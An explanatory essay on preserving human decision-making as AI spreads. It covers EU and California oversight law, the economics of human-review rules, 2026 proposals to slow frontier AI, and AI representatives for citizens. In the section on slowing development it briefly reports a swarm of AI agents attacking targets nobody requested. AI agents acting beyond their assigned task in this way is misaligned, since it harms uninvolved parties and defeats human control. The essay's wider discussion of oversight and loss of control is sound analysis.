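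Kulveit and colleagues use the term "ecosystem alignment" for research on how whole institutions, such as an economy or government made up of people and AI systems, could keep serving people. Universities could start this research now, but nobody has convincingly described what success would look like, and the answers may come too late. This gap helps explain why, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Better statistics, legal limits and faster voting could provide more time, but researchers would still need to develop such a plan.

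### What the law asks of the person who signs

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams, among other uses. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its decisions and stop it. The article also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

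None of these duties requires a person to make each decision. A lender whose AI system decides 1,000 applications an hour could probably comply by appointing a few trained officers who can reverse refusals and switch the system off. Most of the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

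An older European rule depends more on who really decides. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. But a signature on a loan file doesn't show how heavily the officer relied on the score.

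California's SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that if an employer relies "primarily" on a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on a system and who to contact about it.

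The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how human review could work. An AI system checks timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer then reads the employee's file, finds that the employee was on protected leave, and rejects the output.

But the reviewer may corroborate the output with either the information it was based on or other evidence, such as personnel records. In this example, the output was based on timecards, which correctly show that the employee was absent. A reviewer with 30 cases a day has 16 minutes for each, and might check only the timecards and confirm the mistake. An employer can also avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the output was only one of several factors.

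Requiring a human signature still has some value. A reviewer who approves 99 cases out of 100 might refuse to dismiss everyone who joined a union, and could tell a journalist about the request. So the rule can preserve a veto over flagrant abuse even when the AI system makes the routine decisions. Preserving human judgment in routine cases would cost employers more, because the law would have to limit how many cases each reviewer handles, or make reviewers record their own view of some cases before they see the system's decision.

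SB 947 also leaves out hiring and promotion. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because it placed notification duties on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, he also signed a law in the 2026 package that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

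California's laws mostly restrict how employers use AI to monitor staff and choose whom to dismiss, as Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* points out. They don't stop employers from replacing workers with AI. A manager who personally decides to replace 500 clerks with AI complies with SB 947 and only has to state the reason in the layoff notice.

### When a rule costs more than the profit

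Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs $95 to make, so its margin is 5%. A rule that requires human decisions then raises its costs by 10%, to $104.50. To earn the same $5 profit, the firm must charge $109.50.

| Who follows the rule | Price rivals can charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100 | It loses $4.50 per sale, or loses its customers |
| Every firm in one country | $100 | Foreign firms take its sales at home and abroad |
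| Every firm in one country, with a $9.50 charge on imports | $109.50 at home, $100 abroad | Its firms keep their home market but lose exports |
| Every firm in all trading countries | $109.50 | No firm loses sales to a rival that ignores the rule |

A firm could afford to follow a cheaper rule by itself. If the rule added only 3% to costs, the firm would still earn $2.15 per sale, though its investors would earn less than its rivals' investors. Some customers might also pay extra for a firm that keeps people in charge. A single country can protect human decisions more easily in local services, because a patient who needs a nurse at home can't get that care from abroad. If every local clinic has to follow the rule, they all raise their prices and stay in business.

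Border charges extend this protection to goods, but officials would have to know how a foreign firm makes its decisions. The European Union already applies a similar charge to the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. Officials can estimate that carbon from a factory's fuel use, but a hammer from a company run by people looks just like one from a company run by AI. The charge also doesn't help exporters. The government could refund their $9.50, but trade rules generally allow governments to refund sales taxes on exports, not the cost of following regulations.

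Governments can also refuse to buy from firms that ignore the rule. Suppose a firm sells 15% of its output to the state and can keep those contracts only by following the rule throughout its business. If it complied, it would lose $4.50 on each private sale at $100, so the state would have to pay about $158 for the $100 product to make complying more profitable than giving up the contracts. If the state buys 70% of the output, as it might from an arms manufacturer, it has to pay only about $109. Purchasing rules are therefore most useful in fields like defence and public health care, where the state is the main customer.

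An agreement among all trading partners removes the disadvantage, but customers pay 9.5% more and each country can gain by leaving. A firm in a country that drops the rule could charge $105, undercut everyone else and still double its profit to $10. The other countries could threaten that country with border charges, but only if they noticed it had dropped the rule.

The rule also becomes harder to keep as AI improves. If AI cuts the firm's other costs in half, to $47.50, and the human decisions still cost $9.50, the rule adds 20% to costs instead of 10%. A country that could afford to follow the rule on its own at first might be unable to ten years later.

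### Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies face the same problem when they consider slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

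*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government support because such agreements can be legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

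Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public.

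Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle emergencies, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. They didn't expect the two countries to discuss AI governance as a whole.

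Presidents Trump and Xi came closer to protecting human decisions when they met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. A general with two minutes to approve an AI system's plan would count as "involved" but have little real authority over the decision.

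Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) called for US legislation. Its proposals included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law in response.

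Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. If audits cost $10 million a year, they add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion and 50% to the costs of a company that spends $20 million. Such rules could therefore leave fewer companies in control of AI. Exempting small companies would avoid that, but small companies can build dangerous models too.

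These initiatives mostly address accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI, but Amodei also lists economic disruption among the risks and says slowing down would give the public more time to discuss how to use AI. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to develop, and a 90-day wait extends this to nine months. Over three years, companies would produce four generations instead of six. Voters could use the extra time to secure taxes or shares while employers still need their work, but insurers could keep replacing clerks with existing AI in the meantime.

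Outside evaluators at AI companies also wouldn't check whether an insurer's staff still understand its decisions. If the evaluators make AI more reliable, the insurer has less reason to employ human reviewers. Methods for checking on AI companies might help governments enforce other agreements, but checking the millions of firms that may use the most advanced models would be harder than checking the few companies that train them.

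OpenAI's leaders came closest to the redundancy argument on the day of Amodei's second essay, when they proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Ya Libnan quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This worry doesn't depend on AI disobeying anyone. But AI could make most workers redundant without being much smarter than people, if it did the same work for less money.

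### AI that represents ordinary people

Governments could help people keep up with AI instead of slowing it down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI representatives that faithfully argue for people's interests and work as fast as other AI systems. Suppose a government publishes a 900-page bill on Monday and parliament votes on Friday. A tenant's AI representative could read the bill overnight and warn her that one clause removes her right to appeal an automated eviction. It could then find thousands of other tenants with the same objection and help them write to their members of parliament.

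Cheap AI representatives would help most when many people each lose a little. Suppose a change in the law costs a million people $50 each and earns a company $20 million. The people lose $50 million in total, but few of them would spend a week fighting over $50, so the company's lobbyists may face hardly any opposition. If AI representatives could organise everyone for $1 each, people would have $1 million for a campaign, and each would be $49 better off if it succeeded. The representatives could also vote people's shares according to their wishes, so small shareholders wouldn't have to leave those votes to a fund manager.

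But most AI representatives would probably run on models from a few large companies. A user in a dispute with one of those companies might get worse advice and never notice. Governments could fund independent models, or give the providers a legal duty of loyalty like a lawyer's. Governments would also have to check identities, because one person could otherwise run a million representatives for people who don't exist.

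A tenant who approves every letter and vote without reading them in effect gives up her authority to her representative, even if it is loyal. She could keep more control by choosing her priorities and reading the arguments on a few important questions, but many people may not want to take the time.

The company can also hire AI lobbyists with far more computing power. Tenants would still be better off with a competent representative than with none, particularly where a court or regulator has to answer their arguments. But a representative can't restore bargaining power that tenants have already lost, so having one is most useful while people still have votes, shares and legal rights to use.

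### What people would give up

Trump opposes rules that he says would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Slowing AI could do great harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save a million lives a year, each month of delay would lead to about 83,000 deaths. Slower growth would also keep some people poor for longer, and a country that slowed down alone could lose its lead to an authoritarian rival.

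Amodei nevertheless thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In a world of eight billion people, a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. That could justify a long wait for cures. The same wait is harder to justify if it only prevents people from losing influence while they live in comfort. Someone who needs a cure to survive might reasonably accept having less say in how society works.

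Requiring people to make the final decisions doesn't delay new models, but it can make the decisions worse. Suppose an AI system wrongly diagnoses 20 patients in 1,000. A doctor reviews all the diagnoses and overrules 50, correcting 15 mistakes but replacing 35 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The number of wrong diagnoses doubles to 40. If AI became this much better than doctors, a law that gave doctors the final say would harm patients. People could still decide how much to spend on health care and which risks are acceptable, and let the AI system make the diagnoses.

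Such a division would also be easier to maintain under competition. A parliament that passes 200 laws a year can debate each one for days without slowing down hospitals or factories, while a lender that decides 1,000 applications an hour can't wait for a person to review them all. So a country could reserve lawmaking, senior appointments and command of the police for people without slowing its economy much. Those people would need sources of information that don't all depend on the same AI system. War is harder, because a side that waits for human decisions could lose within minutes. People can keep control there only if both sides accept the delay and can check that the other does too.
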